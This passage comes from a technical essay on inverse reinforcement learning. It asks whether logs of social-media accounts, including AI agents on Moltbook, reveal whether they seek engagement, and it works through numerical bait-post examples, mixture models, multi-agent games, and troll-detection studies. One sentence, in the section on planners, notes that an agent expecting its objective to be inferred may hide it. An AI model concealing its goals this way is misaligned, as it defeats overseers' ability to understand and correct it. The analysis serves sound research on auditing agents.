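Suppose the analyst sets the reward of a plain post to zero, whether or not the previous post was answered. An agent that values responses violates this convention, because it receives 1 for each hour in the answered state even if it writes a plain post. Under the convention, the only reward that fits the log gives 0.36 to bait and nothing to responses. The analyst will therefore report that every agent in the table values bait, and will predict that they all keep writing it 58.9% of the time when users stop responding. This prediction is wrong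 for the three agents that post to get responses.

*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) puts this convention and several others into one form. The analyst picks an anchor policy and a function g(s), and requires the anchor policy's average immediate reward in each state to equal g(s). Special cases include setting one action's reward to zero and making the rewards in each state sum to zero. In the bait log, with plain posts as the anchor, g is in effect the analyst's opinion about engagement. The inferred value of a response is 0 if g is 0 in both states, and 1 if g is 1 in the answered state and 0 in the unanswered one. Hao and colleagues study how to carry a reward from one environment into another with as little statistical error as possible once g is fixed. Their guarantees cover only the estimation of the chosen reward, so the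 analyst needs some other basis for choosing g.

In economics, one action sometimes has a natural reward of zero, such as a firm staying out of a market and making no profit. The analyst can't assume the same of posting nothing, the obvious equivalent for an account, because a silent account can still receive replies to its earlier posts, and whether it values them is what the analyst is trying to find out.

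The analyst can also restrict the reward to a weighted sum of a few features, such as replies received and product mentions. Rolland and colleagues give a rank condition for this case as well, and it is easier to meet with fewer features. But if the analyst leaves out a feature that matters, they may attribute its effect to one they included, as did the analyst of the bait log who let the reward depend only on responses.

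Data can sometimes refute such a restriction. Cao and colleagues work out when a reward that depends only on the state, not the action, can explain a policy. There are many more equations than unknowns, so most policies cannot be explained this way. If the account wrote bait 58.9% of the time after an unanswered post and 70% after an answered one, no reward for responses alone could produce both figures, because bait raises the chance of a response by the same amount in each state. The actual account passes the test because it wrote bait 58.9% of the time in both states. The agent with a taste for bait also passes, so passing does not confirm the restriction.

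An end date can help identify the reward if the analyst also assumes that the reward stays the same over time. Cao and colleagues prove that the reward is then identifiable up to a constant if the actions lead to varied enough outcomes and the analyst knows how much the agent values the final state. For example, an account might close at midnight and get nothing from replies that arrive later. For its last post, an engagement-seeker would have no reason to prefer bait and would choose it half the time, while an agent with a taste for bait would still choose it 58.9% of the time. The analyst would need many accounts or repeated campaigns to measure how often last posts are bait, and the agent would have to know the end date.

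Finally, suppose the analyst has only the single bait log and asks only whether w, the weight on responses, is above zero. With γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, every reward on the line satisfies w = 1 − b/0.36, so w is positive exactly when b, the taste for bait, is below 0.36. Concluding from this log that the account pursues engagement therefore means assuming that it would have written bait less than 58.9% of the time if it had no interest in responses. That might be a fair guess for a human author, but an AI account's style may come from training text or a prompt, so the assumption needs separate evidence, such as samples of the same model's writing where no responses are possible.

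### Ambiguity that is harmless for one use and harmful for another

When several rewards fit the data, whether the ambiguity matters depends on what the analyst wants to do with the reward. Skalse and Abate make this precise by comparing the set of rewards that fit the data with the set that would serve a given purpose equally well. If every reward in the first set is also in the second, the ambiguity is harmless for that purpose.

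All rewards that fit a noisily optimal agent's policy give the same difference in value between any two policies, so an analyst can use any of them to find which way of posting serves the account best on today's platform. For a perfect maximiser, the rewards that fit its full set of optimal actions give the same best options, but usually differ on how the inferior ones compare.

A reward that fits an agent's behaviour in one environment may not predict its behaviour in another. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies identically, to 1, where they can rank them in exactly opposite ways. They prove that if the transition probabilities change in even one state, however slightly, some of the rewards that fitted the old behaviour lie at the maximum distance from each other in the new environment. Any change in the discount factor,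 however small, has the same effect, except in environments where actions make no difference to what happens next.

The bait log shows how the last point can happen. Suppose an agent values a response at 1,000 and strongly dislikes writing bait, with b = −359.64. The two motives almost cancel, so it writes bait 58.9% of the time, which fits the log. If bait's response rate falls from 0.6 to 0.59, the agent almost stops writing bait. A second agent, which values a response at −1,000 and has b = 360.36, also fits the log, but after the same change it writes almost nothing but bait.

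Nobody would seriously propose either agent. The main limit of the result is that it describes the worst case over all rewards, including extreme ones. If the analyst can justify assuming that w lies between −2 and 2, the slip to 0.59 moves the predicted share of bait by less than half a percentage point. The bound on w, not the log, then makes predictions for small changes fairly safe.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that Skalse and Abate's test is all-or-nothing, since it fails a set of rewards regardless of how much harm their disagreement does. They propose choosing the answer that minimises the largest loss any reward in the set could cause. Each further piece of data removes candidates and can only reduce this worst-case loss. Suppose the analyst is sure that w lies between 0 and 1. Under the rewards that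 fit the bait log, the share of bait would then be between 50% and 58.9% once users stop responding. A forecast of 54.5% can't miss by more than about 4.5 percentage points, which may be accurate enough for planning moderation. The analyst still can't determine the agent's motive, because the set includes rewards under which it seeks responses and rewards under which it doesn't care about them.

Economists accept the risk of extrapolating when they have little other way to answer a question. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark's tax on new cars, which has long been among the highest in the world and has hardly varied. Past records could not show how Danes would behave under a much lower tax, so the researchers inferred preferences from behaviour under the high tax and used them to simulate the alternatives. Rawat and Rust nonetheless count identification among the basic problems still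 facing both economics and machine learning.

### Mistaken models

So far the analyst has had the right behavioural model. Skalse and Abate also determine exactly which mistakes in the model leave the inferred reward with the correct ranking of policies. For the softmax rule with a bonus for randomness, the only such mistake is a wrong noise level, which changes the size of a response's inferred worth but not its sign. For the model of a perfect maximiser, no mistake preserves the ranking.

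The requirements are looser if the analyst only needs to know which behaviour is best. Skalse and Abate show this for Boltzmann rationality, a close relative of the softmax rule that applies the same formula to the Q values of a perfect maximiser. An analyst who assumes this model will find the right optimal behaviour for any agent that gives every action some chance and takes the best actions most often in every state. This allows for many kinds of mistakes, but not for a systematic bias, such as that of a language model that would gain from a short reply but nearly always writes a long one.

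Mistakes about the discount factor or the transition probabilities are more dangerous. Skalse and Abate prove that, under the standard models, even a tiny mistake in either can put the inferred reward halfway along their distance scale, where it has almost nothing to do with the true one. As with changed environments, this happens because large terms that cancel under one set of values do not cancel under another. For example, a potential of 1,000 that cancels at a discount factor of 0.90 leaves a remainder of 10 at 0.91.

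A wrong transition model can distort the inferred reward even when no true rewards are extreme. Suppose the analyst correctly assumes that an account cares only about responses, but estimates the response rates from an incomplete archive. If the crawler missed 70% of the responses to bait, perhaps because busy threads are harder to collect, bait will appear to draw a response with probability 0.18 instead of 0.6. Plain posts, fully recorded, stay at 0.2. Bait now seems slightly worse at getting responses, yet the account prefers it, so the analyst must infer that responses have negative value to the account. The calculation gives a value of −20 instead of 1 and fits the observed policy perfectly. This sort of error is a real possibility because the public copies of Moltbook's comments have large gaps.

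Small errors in the measured policy can also make the inferred reward badly wrong. Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous behavioural model rules this out, however small the error. Their proof uses rewards close to zero. An agent that values a response at 0.01 writes bait 50.1% of the time, and one that values it at −0.01 writes bait 49.9% of the time, so a slight error can reverse the sign of the inferred reward. They consider such weak preferences unlikely and suggest excluding them by assuming that preferences have a minimum strength. That assumption is harder to justify for an AI account, because one possibility under study is that it has no interest in engagement.

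### Can the decision procedure be inferred as well?

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that behaviour alone is not enough to infer an agent's behavioural model and reward together, so joint inference from behaviour cannot remove the risk of assuming a wrong model. The paper describes an agent by a reward and a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward into a policy. For every policy and every reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward. The one-line proof is that a planner may ignore the reward and always produce the observed policy.

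Many explanations therefore fit an account that always writes bait. It may have a reward for getting responses and plan well. It may have no reward and a planner that always outputs bait. It may have a reward for writing bait and take whichever action gives the most immediate reward. Or it may have a reward for avoiding responses and a planner that reliably picks the worst action for that reward.

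Armstrong and Mindermann's main argument is that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't identify the reward. They measure the simplicity of an object by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any planner and reward that fit the behaviour also determine the policy, so together they can't be much simpler than the policy itself. A planner that produces this policy whatever the reward needs hardly any description beyond the policy, so it is among the simplest explanations available. A realistic description of an agent's goals and biases contains more detail, so a preference for simplicity counts against it. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds only a few symbols to the program, so simplicity can't determine even the sign of the reward. The argument is partly informal, because program length depends on the programming language and someone could design a language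 that favours the realistic description.

When an account on the changed platform drops bait that no longer works, we can infer that it values responses only if we assume that it tends to choose what serves its goals. An agent that hates responses and always acts against its own interest would make the same choices as this account on every platform, so further environments would not expose it. Minimal competence is a mild assumption that people make about each other all the time. Armstrong and Mindermann accept assumptions of this kind, which they call normative, but claim that observation can't supply them.

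*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a later post by one of the paper's authors, compares the problem to a pair of physical theories that make identical predictions. No data will ever change their relative probability, and either works equally well for prediction. By the same reasoning, the result applies to the claim that engagement is an AI agent's actual goal, but not to whether its account would change its posts to get more responses. The latter is a question about behaviour, and all explanations that predict the same behaviour imply the same answer.

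Another response is to learn the planner from separate data. Skalse and Abate cite a 2019 study by Shah and colleagues, who learned the behavioural model and the reward in separate steps and ran into significant practical difficulties. Researchers rarely know a person's true reward in any task. AI agents are easier in this respect, because a researcher can give the same model an objective, record how it acts, and use the results to interpret the behaviour of accounts with unknown objectives. This works only if the account runs the same model with similar software and instructions, and a public log does not record any of these.

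Language-model agents can, in practice, have planners that ignore the reward. One example is a schedule that posts a provocative question at nine every morning. A prompt that requires a question in every post is close to another. A model may also write bait without weighing future responses, because the people who wrote its training text did so in similar threads. The softmax rule will still assign a reward to each of these accounts, and a single log cannot show that the rule does not apply.

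These accounts may also react differently when users change. The scheduled account will carry on as before. An imitating model that can see its posts going unanswered might stop posting bait, because people in its training text gave up in the same situation. Its log could then match that of an agent that plans for responses. An agent that expects its observers to infer its objective may hide it. The identification theorems exclude this possibility by assuming that behaviour follows from the reward in the stated way.

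## Statistical theory of mixed and interacting accounts

The single-account theorems assume a long record, but many accounts post too little to provide one, so an analyst may want to pool accounts. On a social platform, these accounts belong to a mix of humans and AI agents with different objectives, and the log does not label their types. The accounts also react to each other, so other agents are part of the environment that the theorems take as given.

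### What pooling does to the inferred reward

In the earlier example, bait gets a response with probability 0.6, a plain post gets one with probability 0.2, the discount factor is 0.9 and the noise level is 1. Suppose now that half the accounts write bait 90% of the time and half write it 50% of the time, whether or not their last post got a response. The analyst assumes that the reward depends only on responses, so in the analyst's model the log-odds of bait equal 0.36 times the worth of a response.

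For the first group, the log-odds are 2.20, so the value of a response is about 6.1. For the second group, both the log-odds and the value of a response are zero. The pooled rate of bait is 70%, with log-odds of 0.85, so an analyst who ignores the groups will conclude that every account values a response at about 2.35. No account has that value, and it is lower than the average of the true values, about 3.05, because pooling averages the groups' rates, not their log-odds.

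The pooled value can still forecast totals fairly well. If bait's response rate fell to 0.4, all the log-odds would halve, and the pooled model would predict 60.4% bait when the true figure would be 62.5%. But one group would post 75% bait and the other 50%, so the forecast would be 10 to 15 percentage points off for every account. The pooled model also implies that all accounts pursue responses moderately, when half do so strongly and half not at all.

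### Separating the types by repeated observation

One post per account gives only the overall bait rate of 70%, so it cannot reveal the groups. Several posts from the same account give more information, because an account that has written bait is more likely to belong to the first group and so to write bait again. The table compares four populations that all write bait 70% of the time.

| Population | First two posts both bait | First three posts all bait |
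|---|---|---|
| Half write bait 90% of the time, half 50% | 53% | 42.7% |
| A fifth write it 30% of the time, four fifths 80% | 53% | 41.5% |
| All write it 70% of the time | 49% | 34.3% |
| All are alike but tend to repeat their last choice | 53% | 40.1% |

Two posts per account are enough to rule out the third population but not to distinguish the first from the second, even though the accounts in these two have very different objectives. Half the accounts in the first have no interest in responses, while in the second a fifth dislike them, valuing each at −2.35, and the rest value each at 3.85.

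Counting explains why three posts are the minimum. With two types and a yes-or-no choice there are three unknowns, namely the two bait rates and the share of accounts in one group. If the order of the posts carries no information, two posts per account yield two independent frequencies, and three posts yield three. Three are also enough if the two types really differ. Call the sum of the two bait rates S and their product T. Each rate x satisfies x² = Sx − T. Averaging this equation over the accounts, and then averaging it again after multiplying by x, gives

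0.53 = 0.7S − T and 0.427 = 0.53S − 0.7T.

The solution is S = 1.4 and T = 0.45, so the rates are 0.9 and 0.5. Since the overall rate is 70%, each share must be one half.

This calculation assumes exact frequencies. In practice, an analyst would need about 7,000 accounts before the gap between 42.7% and 41.5% reached two standard errors. Longer records separate the groups much better. With 20 posts per account, assigning every account with at least 15 baits to the first group misplaces about 1.6% of accounts. The Moltbook archive described earlier averages about 15 posts per agent, but that average does not show how many agents posted fewer than three times.

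### What the mixture theorems require

K types with fixed rates of a yes-or-no choice have 2K − 1 unknowns, so five types would need at least nine posts per account. Economists reduce this requirement by using covariates, which are recorded circumstances that change from one choice to the next, such as whether the last post got an answer. *Nonparametric Identification of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices* (Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2009) shows that three periods can be enough under certain conditions. The covariates must take at least as many values as there are types, and changes in them must shift the choices of different types in sufficiently different ways. In this simple case, the covariates must also evolve by the same rule for every type. That last condition would fail if users recognised some AI accounts and stopped answering them, because the chance of an answer would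 then depend on the type.

In the table's fourth population, all accounts have the same policy, but each is more likely to write bait after bait (76%) than after a plain post (57%). Records of only two posts per account can't distinguish this habit from a mixture of types. Kasahara and Shimotsu prove that an analyst can separate habit from type if the process is stationary and depends only on the previous period, and if the records cover at least six periods.

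Each account must also stay the same type throughout the record. If an operator rewrites the prompt halfway through, a 90% account may become a 50% account, and the analyst would then infer a third type that doesn't exist. A longer record makes it easier to assign an account to a type, but it also leaves more time for such a change.

Even when all the conditions hold, a mixture theorem identifies each type's policy and the share of accounts that follow it, but not the type's reward. The single-account ambiguity applies to every recovered type, so a taste for bait and a worth of 6.1 for responses would explain the first group's 90% equally well.

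### Inverse reinforcement learning with several intentions

Machine-learning researchers group the records and infer a reward for each group together. In *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011) treat the unknown group of each trajectory as missing data. One of their motivating examples is surveillance of a train station, where some people come to travel and others to collect passengers. The method represents each intention by a set of weights on known features, and the analyst chooses the number of intentions in advance.

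Their algorithm, expectation-maximisation, starts from a guess and alternates between two steps. Suppose it starts with two clusters, each with half the accounts. The first cluster's reward implies that 80% of posts are bait, and the second's implies 60%. The expectation step computes the probability that each record came from each cluster. An account with three baits has a 70% chance of belonging to the first cluster, and one with three plain posts has an 11% chance. The maximisation step then fits a new reward to each cluster, weighting each record by its probability of belonging to that cluster, and updates the cluster sizes. Repeating both steps on the example data can move the clusters towards 90% and 50%. At those values, an account with three baits has an 85% chance of belonging to the first cluster.

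The procedure can also stop at a poor solution that no small change improves. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *LiMIIRL*, reduce this risk by clustering the records by their features and starting the algorithm from those clusters. They prove that this starting point is near-optimal if the kinds of behaviour are sufficiently separate. *Model-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Intention, Unlabeled, and Overlapping Demonstrations* deals with records that several intentions share, which the earlier clustering methods cannot handle. Overlap seems likely on a platform, where an account that seeks replies and one that sells a product may both spend most of the day writing ordinary comments.

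The number of clusters is harder to choose when the number of objectives is unknown. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes Bayesian methods that infer this number from the data, and introduces its own method, which also allows nonlinear rewards. The new method assumes a known model of the environment, which for a platform would mean knowing how users respond to every kind of post.

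*Truly Batch Model-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning about Multiple Intentions* (Ramponi, Likmeta and colleagues, 2020) avoids that requirement. If a policy is optimal for a reward, no small adjustment to the policy can raise the total reward. The method uses the log to estimate how a small adjustment would change the total of each feature. It then looks for feature weights under which these changes cancel, allowing for sampling error. The analyst must still set the number of clusters. The weights also cannot be negative, so if replies are one of the features, the method cannot show that an account avoids them.

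Ramponi and colleagues group agents by what they pursue, even when they pursue it in different ways. They tested their method in a simulated grid where some agents walked through puddles to reach a goal and others took either of two equally good routes around the puddles. The method correctly put the agents on the two dry routes in one cluster, and it clustered more accurately than the 2011 algorithm. It also recovered the right weights when it pooled data from the two routes, which it could not do from one of these agents alone.

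Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026), in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cluster the behaviour before inferring any reward. They train a neural network to turn each trajectory into a list of numbers. During training, the network processes each trajectory twice with different random parts switched off, and learns to place the two results close together and those of other trajectories further away. An algorithm then links neighbouring trajectories in a graph and finds densely connected groups, so the analyst does not need to specify the number of groups. A standard method then infers a reward for each group. In their experiments, this approach beat Ess-InfoGAIL, which fixes the number of groups in advance. If the approach fails, the analyst can also see whether the clustering or the reward inference was at fault.

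But similar behaviour does not imply a shared objective. The earlier agents that wrote bait 58.9% of the time included some that sought responses and one that disliked them, and any method that compares only behaviour would put them in one cluster. Agents that share an objective but differ in patience may also be put in different clusters. Yao and colleagues designed algorithms for this case that fit one reward to all agents and a separate discount factor to each. To use them, the analyst must assume that the agents share an objective, which is part of what a platform study is meant to establish.

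### A cluster is not a kind of author

The analyst cannot tell from these calculations whether a person or a program runs an account. Suppose half the accounts in the bait example are human and half are AI agents. All the AI agents could be in the 90% group, or each group could be half human. The posts and the clusters would have the same distribution in both cases.

Ramponi and colleagues also applied their method to 14 Twitter accounts, which it grouped into three clusters. They inspected one cluster and found a bot, a company and two human-resources managers, all of which they described as commercial accounts. That is a sensible description of what the four have in common, and it applies to both human and automated accounts.

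To estimate how many AI agents a cluster contains, an analyst needs accounts whose authorship is known from another source. If 40 of 50 verified AI accounts fell into the 90% group, AI agents would probably be common there, provided the verified accounts were typical. Finding reliable labels on live platforms is a separate practical problem.

### When the other accounts adapt

The examples so far treated bait's response rate of 0.6 as a fixed property of the platform. But the responses come from other accounts, which may have goals of their own. If they learn that answering bait brings them nothing, the rate will fall. Researchers model this as a Markov game, which extends the Markov decision process to several players. The next state and each player's reward depend on everyone's actions. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing its policy while the others keep theirs.

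*On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2025) uses the stag hunt to show what an observed equilibrium leaves undetermined. Two hunters each choose between stag and hare. In the paper's version, both receive 3 if they hunt stag together, 1 if they hunt hare together, and nothing if they choose differently. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria.

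Suppose the analyst only sees both hunters hunt stag. Then neither would do better by switching to hare alone. The log contains nothing about either hunter's payoff when the other hunts hare, because that never happened. The next table shows the original game beside two others that Freihaut and Ramponi give as equally consistent with the observation. Each pair lists the first hunter's payoff and then the second's.

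| Choices | Original game | Alternative A | Alternative B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hunt stag | 3, 3 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Only the first hunts stag | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 2 |
| Only the second hunts stag | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, −1 |
| Both hunt hare | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | −10, −10 |

In alternative A, hunting stag is always better, so the equilibrium where both hunt hare disappears. Alternative B also has an equilibrium where one player hunts stag and the other takes advantage by hunting hare. An analyst who inferred either game would misunderstand how the hunters depend on each other.

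The same can happen with two AI agents that always exchange long, careful answers. Each may value long answers for their own sake, or may write them only because the other does. A researcher can use the log to distinguish these motives only if one of the agents sometimes behaves differently.

Different equilibria of the same game can have different values, here 3 and 1. Freihaut and Ramponi contrast this with the single-agent case, where all optimal policies have the same value. They consider requiring the inferred rewards to fit every equilibrium of the true game. But an analyst rarely observes more than one equilibrium, and even computing one is intractable for Markov games in general.

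### Why noisy play helps

Entropy regularisation extends the softmax model to games. Each player favours actions that do well against the other player's actual mix of actions, but gives every action some probability. Game theorists call a pair of such policies a quantal response equilibrium.

In the stag hunt, let x be the advantage of stag over hare when the other player hunts stag, and y the advantage of hare over stag when the other hunts hare. The true values are 3 and 1. If the second player hunts stag with probability ν, the first player's log-odds of stag are

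(νx − (1 − ν)y)/λ₁,

where λ₁ is the first player's noise level. The second player's log-odds have the same form. Freihaut and Ramponi work through a case where the first player hunts stag 78% of the time and the second 89%. These figures correspond to noise levels of 2 and 1, although the paper prints the first as 0.5. An analyst who knows the noise levels and assumes that both players have the same payoffs has two equations in two unknowns:

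0.89x − 0.11y = 2.53 and 0.78x − 0.22y = 2.09.

They give x ≈ 3 and y ≈ 1. This rules out both alternative games, because A has x = 2 and y = −1, and B has x = 0 and y = −9. The four payoffs remain unknown, since only the differences between them affect the choices.

The calculation works because the players have different noise levels. With equal noise levels, they would hunt stag equally often in this game, and the two equations would be the same. The calculation also needs enough variation in play. A small amount of regularisation does not guarantee a single equilibrium, although Freihaut and Ramponi present regularisation as doing so. If both noise levels are 0.2, the game still has one equilibrium where both players almost always hunt stag and another where each does so less than 1% of the time. The equations hold in both, but an analyst could not predict from the exact payoffs alone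 which equilibrium the players would reach.

### What one account's record reveals inside a game

Without assumptions such as identical payoffs, the single-agent theorems recover much less. Freihaut and Ramponi show that these theorems apply only to a player's average reward for each action, weighted by how often the other players take each of their own actions.

Suppose an account's reward for bait is 1 when its rival posts plainly and −1 when the rival also posts bait, because the two then compete for attention. A plain post is worth 0, and posts have no later effects. If the rival writes bait 30% of the time, the account's average reward for bait is 0.4, and it will write bait about 60% of the time. If the rival moves to 50%, the average drops to zero and the account will write bait half the time. An analyst who treats the rival as part of a fixed environment will infer that the account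 now values bait less, although its reward function has not changed.

The number of unknowns grows quickly with the number of players. With two players and four actions each, a player has 16 payoffs in each state, while its policy supplies three independent numbers. With ten such players, each has over a million payoffs in each state, while its policy still supplies only three numbers. Freihaut and Ramponi's upper bound on the data their method needs also grows exponentially with the number of players. When play is noisy, the bound scales with the inverse fourth power of the rarest action's probability, so halving that probability multiplies the bound by 16.

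They obtain a unique reward, up to a constant, by adding two assumptions. The reward must be a sum of one term for each player's action, and the game must be zero-sum, meaning that one player gains what the other loses. The first assumption is hard to accept for conversation, because the value of a reply usually depends on what it replies to.

### Rank conditions for competitive games

*Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the zero-sum assumption but allows the two players' actions to interact. It assumes that the payoff is a weighted sum of known features and that the players are in a quantal response equilibrium with a known noise level. For each player, the log-odds of each other action relative to a reference action give one linear equation for the weights, so if the players have m and n actions, there are m + n − 2 equations in total. The weights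 are identifiable if and only if the number of independent equations equals the number of features. Two accounts with four actions each yield six equations in total, enough to identify at most six weights.

The condition determines when engagement can be separated from style for two accounts that compete for the same audience. Suppose each account can write bait or a plain post, which gives two equations. The two features are how many more replies the first account gets than the second and how much more bait it writes. If bait earns either account an extra 0.4 replies, the first feature is always 0.4 times the second. The equations are then the same except for their sign, and the weight on replies is not identifiable. If bait instead earns the first account an extra 0.6 replies and the second only 0.2, the equations are independent and determine both weights.

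When the rank condition fails, Liao and colleagues construct a set intended to contain all the weights that fit, which is more informative than an arbitrary choice among them. They extend the approach to Markov games, where the transition probabilities must also be estimated. One application they propose is auditing pricing algorithms by inferring their objectives from how they respond to competitors. The model is zero-sum, which suits two firms that dominate a market better than two accounts on a platform, because a lively exchange can bring both accounts more replies. In this model, even one account's taste for writing bait would have to count as a loss to the other.

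### Which assumptions a platform breaks

The theorems assume that the players are known, but a public log does not name voters or silent readers. One operator may also run several accounts that act as a single player. The platform's ranking system affects the outcome too, because it determines which posts each account sees, and its designers may have tuned it for engagement. An analyst who leaves out the ranking system could attribute its effects to the agents.

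Estimating transition probabilities by counting requires them to stay the same throughout the record. They can change when platforms revise their ranking rules, operators replace the models behind their agents, or users tire of a style. If bait's response rate was 0.6 for half the record and 0.2 for the other half, the count will give about 0.4, a rate no account ever faced. Pooling different periods creates the same kind of false average as pooling different accounts. New accounts have a similar effect, because each one changes the transition probabilities for the accounts already there.

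In equilibrium, every player responds to what the others actually do. A new account has had no chance to learn what the others do, and a model with frozen weights and no access to responses may never learn it. Suppose the first hunter in the noisy stag hunt wrongly believes that the second hunts stag only half the time. The first will then hunt stag 62% of the time, and the second, having observed this, will do so 82% of the time. An analyst who assumes equilibrium will calculate x ≈ 0.5 and y ≈ −3.1 instead of the true values, 3 and 1. Because the sign of y is wrong, the analyst will conclude that stag is the better choice whatever the other player does. The two equations fit the observed frequencies exactly, even though one player's mistaken belief has distorted the payoffs inferred for both.

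The earlier finding that votes and comments on Moltbook hardly changed the content of later posts suggests that many agents there do not adapt in the way an equilibrium requires. This could make the analysis easier, because if the accounts around an adaptive agent do not adapt, they form a fixed environment and the single-account theorems apply to that agent. An analyst can test this by checking whether the other accounts change their behaviour after the agent changes its own, though a news event that affects everyone at once could look like mutual adaptation.

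## Observational studies: inverse reinforcement learning on Twitter and Reddit accounts

Several research groups have applied inverse reinforcement learning to the logs of real accounts on Twitter, Reddit and YouTube. People ran most of these accounts, some of them for a Russian propaganda organisation. The researchers did not know the true goal behind any account, so they judged their results by how well they predicted behaviour or distinguished one group of accounts from another, which is weaker evidence about motives than it seems.

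### How people respond to votes and replies

Das and Lavoie (2014), in *The Effects of Feedback on Human Behavior in Social Media*, studied whether feedback changes where Reddit users post next. Their data consist of 174,783 posts and comments by 1,696 users. Each action is a choice among 7,037 subreddits (topic communities). Users in the model have a weight for each subreddit and choose in proportion to these weights, without planning ahead. They tend to return to subreddits where they were rewarded. After each contribution, the model shrinks all the weights slightly, adds most of the reward to the chosen subreddit's weight and spreads the rest over the user's initial interests. The reward is a weighted sum of votes and replies, plus a fixed amount for contributing.

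Suppose a user gives two subreddits a weight of 0.5 each, posts in the first and earns a reward of 0.5. Das and Lavoie estimate that about 34% of a reward goes to the initial interests. If we ignore the shrinking of the weights, they become 0.915 and 0.585, and the chance that the user picks the first subreddit again rises from 50% to 61%.

This model predicted users' next subreddits better than every alternative that Das and Lavoie tried, including a simple one that tracked each user's last 25 contributions. Votes had more influence than replies. The fixed amount was surprisingly large, so in the model even an ignored comment makes the user more likely to return. Das and Lavoie could not settle whether posting changes people's habits or only reveals an interest that had already grown. The same doubt applies to votes, because someone who is getting keener on a subreddit may write better comments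 there, collect more votes and come back often without the votes being the reason. The model also excludes negative weights, so it could not have detected a user who avoids attention.

In this study, "reward" means the lasting effect of past feedback on a user's choices, whereas in the earlier theorems it meant something the agent seeks. Potential shaping therefore doesn't arise, and the study provides evidence about whether users adapt to feedback, but not about what they want.

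De, Singla and colleagues (2019), in *Can A User Anticipate What Her Followers Want?*, tried to separate a user's interest in feedback from their interest in a topic. In their model, the probability that a user posts about topic c at time t is proportional to

exp(κ(Σ a_v q_cv(t) + a_u x_c)).

Here q_cv(t) is the user's current estimate of the chance that follower v will respond to the topic, and a_v is the weight on that follower's response. The user's own liking for the topic is x_c, with weight a_u, and κ sets how consistently the user picks the best topic. As before, the reward is split into engagement and everything else. The weights can be identified because the estimates q change as responses come in, while the model holds the user's own tastes fixed. If q never changed, each topic would have one constant score, and no amount of data could divide it between the two parts.

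De and colleagues then tested statistically whether each user relied on feedback to choose topics. In their datasets, up to 82% of Twitter users and up to 43% of Reddit users did. This result depends heavily on the assumption that users' tastes are fixed. During a World Cup, for example, a user becomes more interested in football while followers also respond more to football posts, so the model would attribute the user's extra football posts to the feedback. Field experiments that vary feedback at random avoid this problem.

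They also proved that a user who always picks the topic that currently looks best can miss out on responses indefinitely, because they never learn that another topic would get more. A user who wants engagement should therefore sometimes try topics that look less promising, so an occasional unpopular post is not evidence that the user doesn't want engagement.

*Learning to Optimize via Wasserstein Deep Inverse Optimal Control* (2018) applies a related method to the posting times of 280,000 Twitter users. It concludes that friends' behaviour influences when 90% of these users post. But news that reaches a circle of friends at once would produce much the same pattern.

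### Russian trolls on Twitter

Luceri, Giordano and Ferrara (2020), in *Detecting Troll Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied Twitter accounts that the US Congress had linked to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran covert influence campaigns. They call these accounts trolls and describe the operators as human. Their sample has 342 trolls and 1,981 other users, whom they found through keywords about the 2016 US election. They first grouped the accounts by their sequences of actions. Trolls made up between 5% and 17% of each of the five resulting clusters, so the grouping hardly separated them from other users.

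They then modelled each account as a Markov decision process with three states and four actions. The state records whether others have just retweeted the account, replied to or mentioned it, or not responded. The account can tweet, retweet, reply or do nothing. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning estimated twelve reward values for each account, one for each state-action pair, and a classifier used these to tell trolls from other users.

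The classifier reached an AUC of 89.1%, meaning it would rank a random troll above a random non-troll 89.1% of the time. It caught 79.5% of the trolls and cleared 83.2% of the other accounts. This is a good result for a method that ignores the text of the tweets, but the classifier's false positives limit its use for policing a platform. If one account in a thousand were a troll, only about one in 200 flagged accounts would be a troll.

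Luceri and colleagues also drew a conclusion about motives, writing that trolls "perform their activity regardless of the feedback they get from non-trolls". Their reasons are that the trolls' estimated reward for tweeting was, on average, higher than the other users' in every state, and that receiving a retweet had less weight in the trolls' rewards.

### What the claim about incentives depends on

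The first reason owes a lot to the form of the reward. Luceri and colleagues describe each pair of state and action by five yes-or-no features, two for the state and three for the action, and make the reward a weighted sum of them. The reward is therefore one number for the state plus another for the action:

r(s,a) = θ(s) + θ(a).

When we compare two actions in the same state, θ(s) cancels, so for any account in the model, troll or not, the extra reward for tweeting instead of doing nothing is the same after a retweet, a reply or no response. The model therefore could not have shown that an account's preference for tweeting depends on feedback, whatever the data. If trolls have a much higher θ for tweeting, that difference will tend to appear in all three states.

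The second reason concerns θ(s), the value of being in a state where others have just retweeted the account, which should reveal an interest in engagement. The agents in the earlier bait example also had rewards of this additive form, with w for the answered state and b for writing bait, and they all wrote bait 58.9% of the time even though w ranged from −1 to 2. So if an action's chance of a response is the same in every state, the additive form is not enough to determine even the sign of w. And if an analyst assumes the same noise level for everyone, trolls who value retweets as much as other people but choose more randomly will seem to value them less.

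When the chances of a response vary between states, the additive form can give a single answer, but only by assuming that the account's preference for each action is the same in every state. Suppose bait gets a response with probability 0.6 after an answered post and 0.4 after an unanswered one, while a plain post always gets one with probability 0.2. An operator with no interest in responses writes bait 60% of the time after an answered post and 50% of the time after an unanswered one. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a noise level of 1, the additive form fits this behaviour perfectly with w ≈ 2.0 and b ≈ −0.4, so the analyst will report that the operator values responses and dislikes writing bait. If the operator swapped the two frequencies, w would be about −2.0. An unrestricted reward, equal to the logarithm of the policy, fits both patterns just as well and gives the two states equal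 value.

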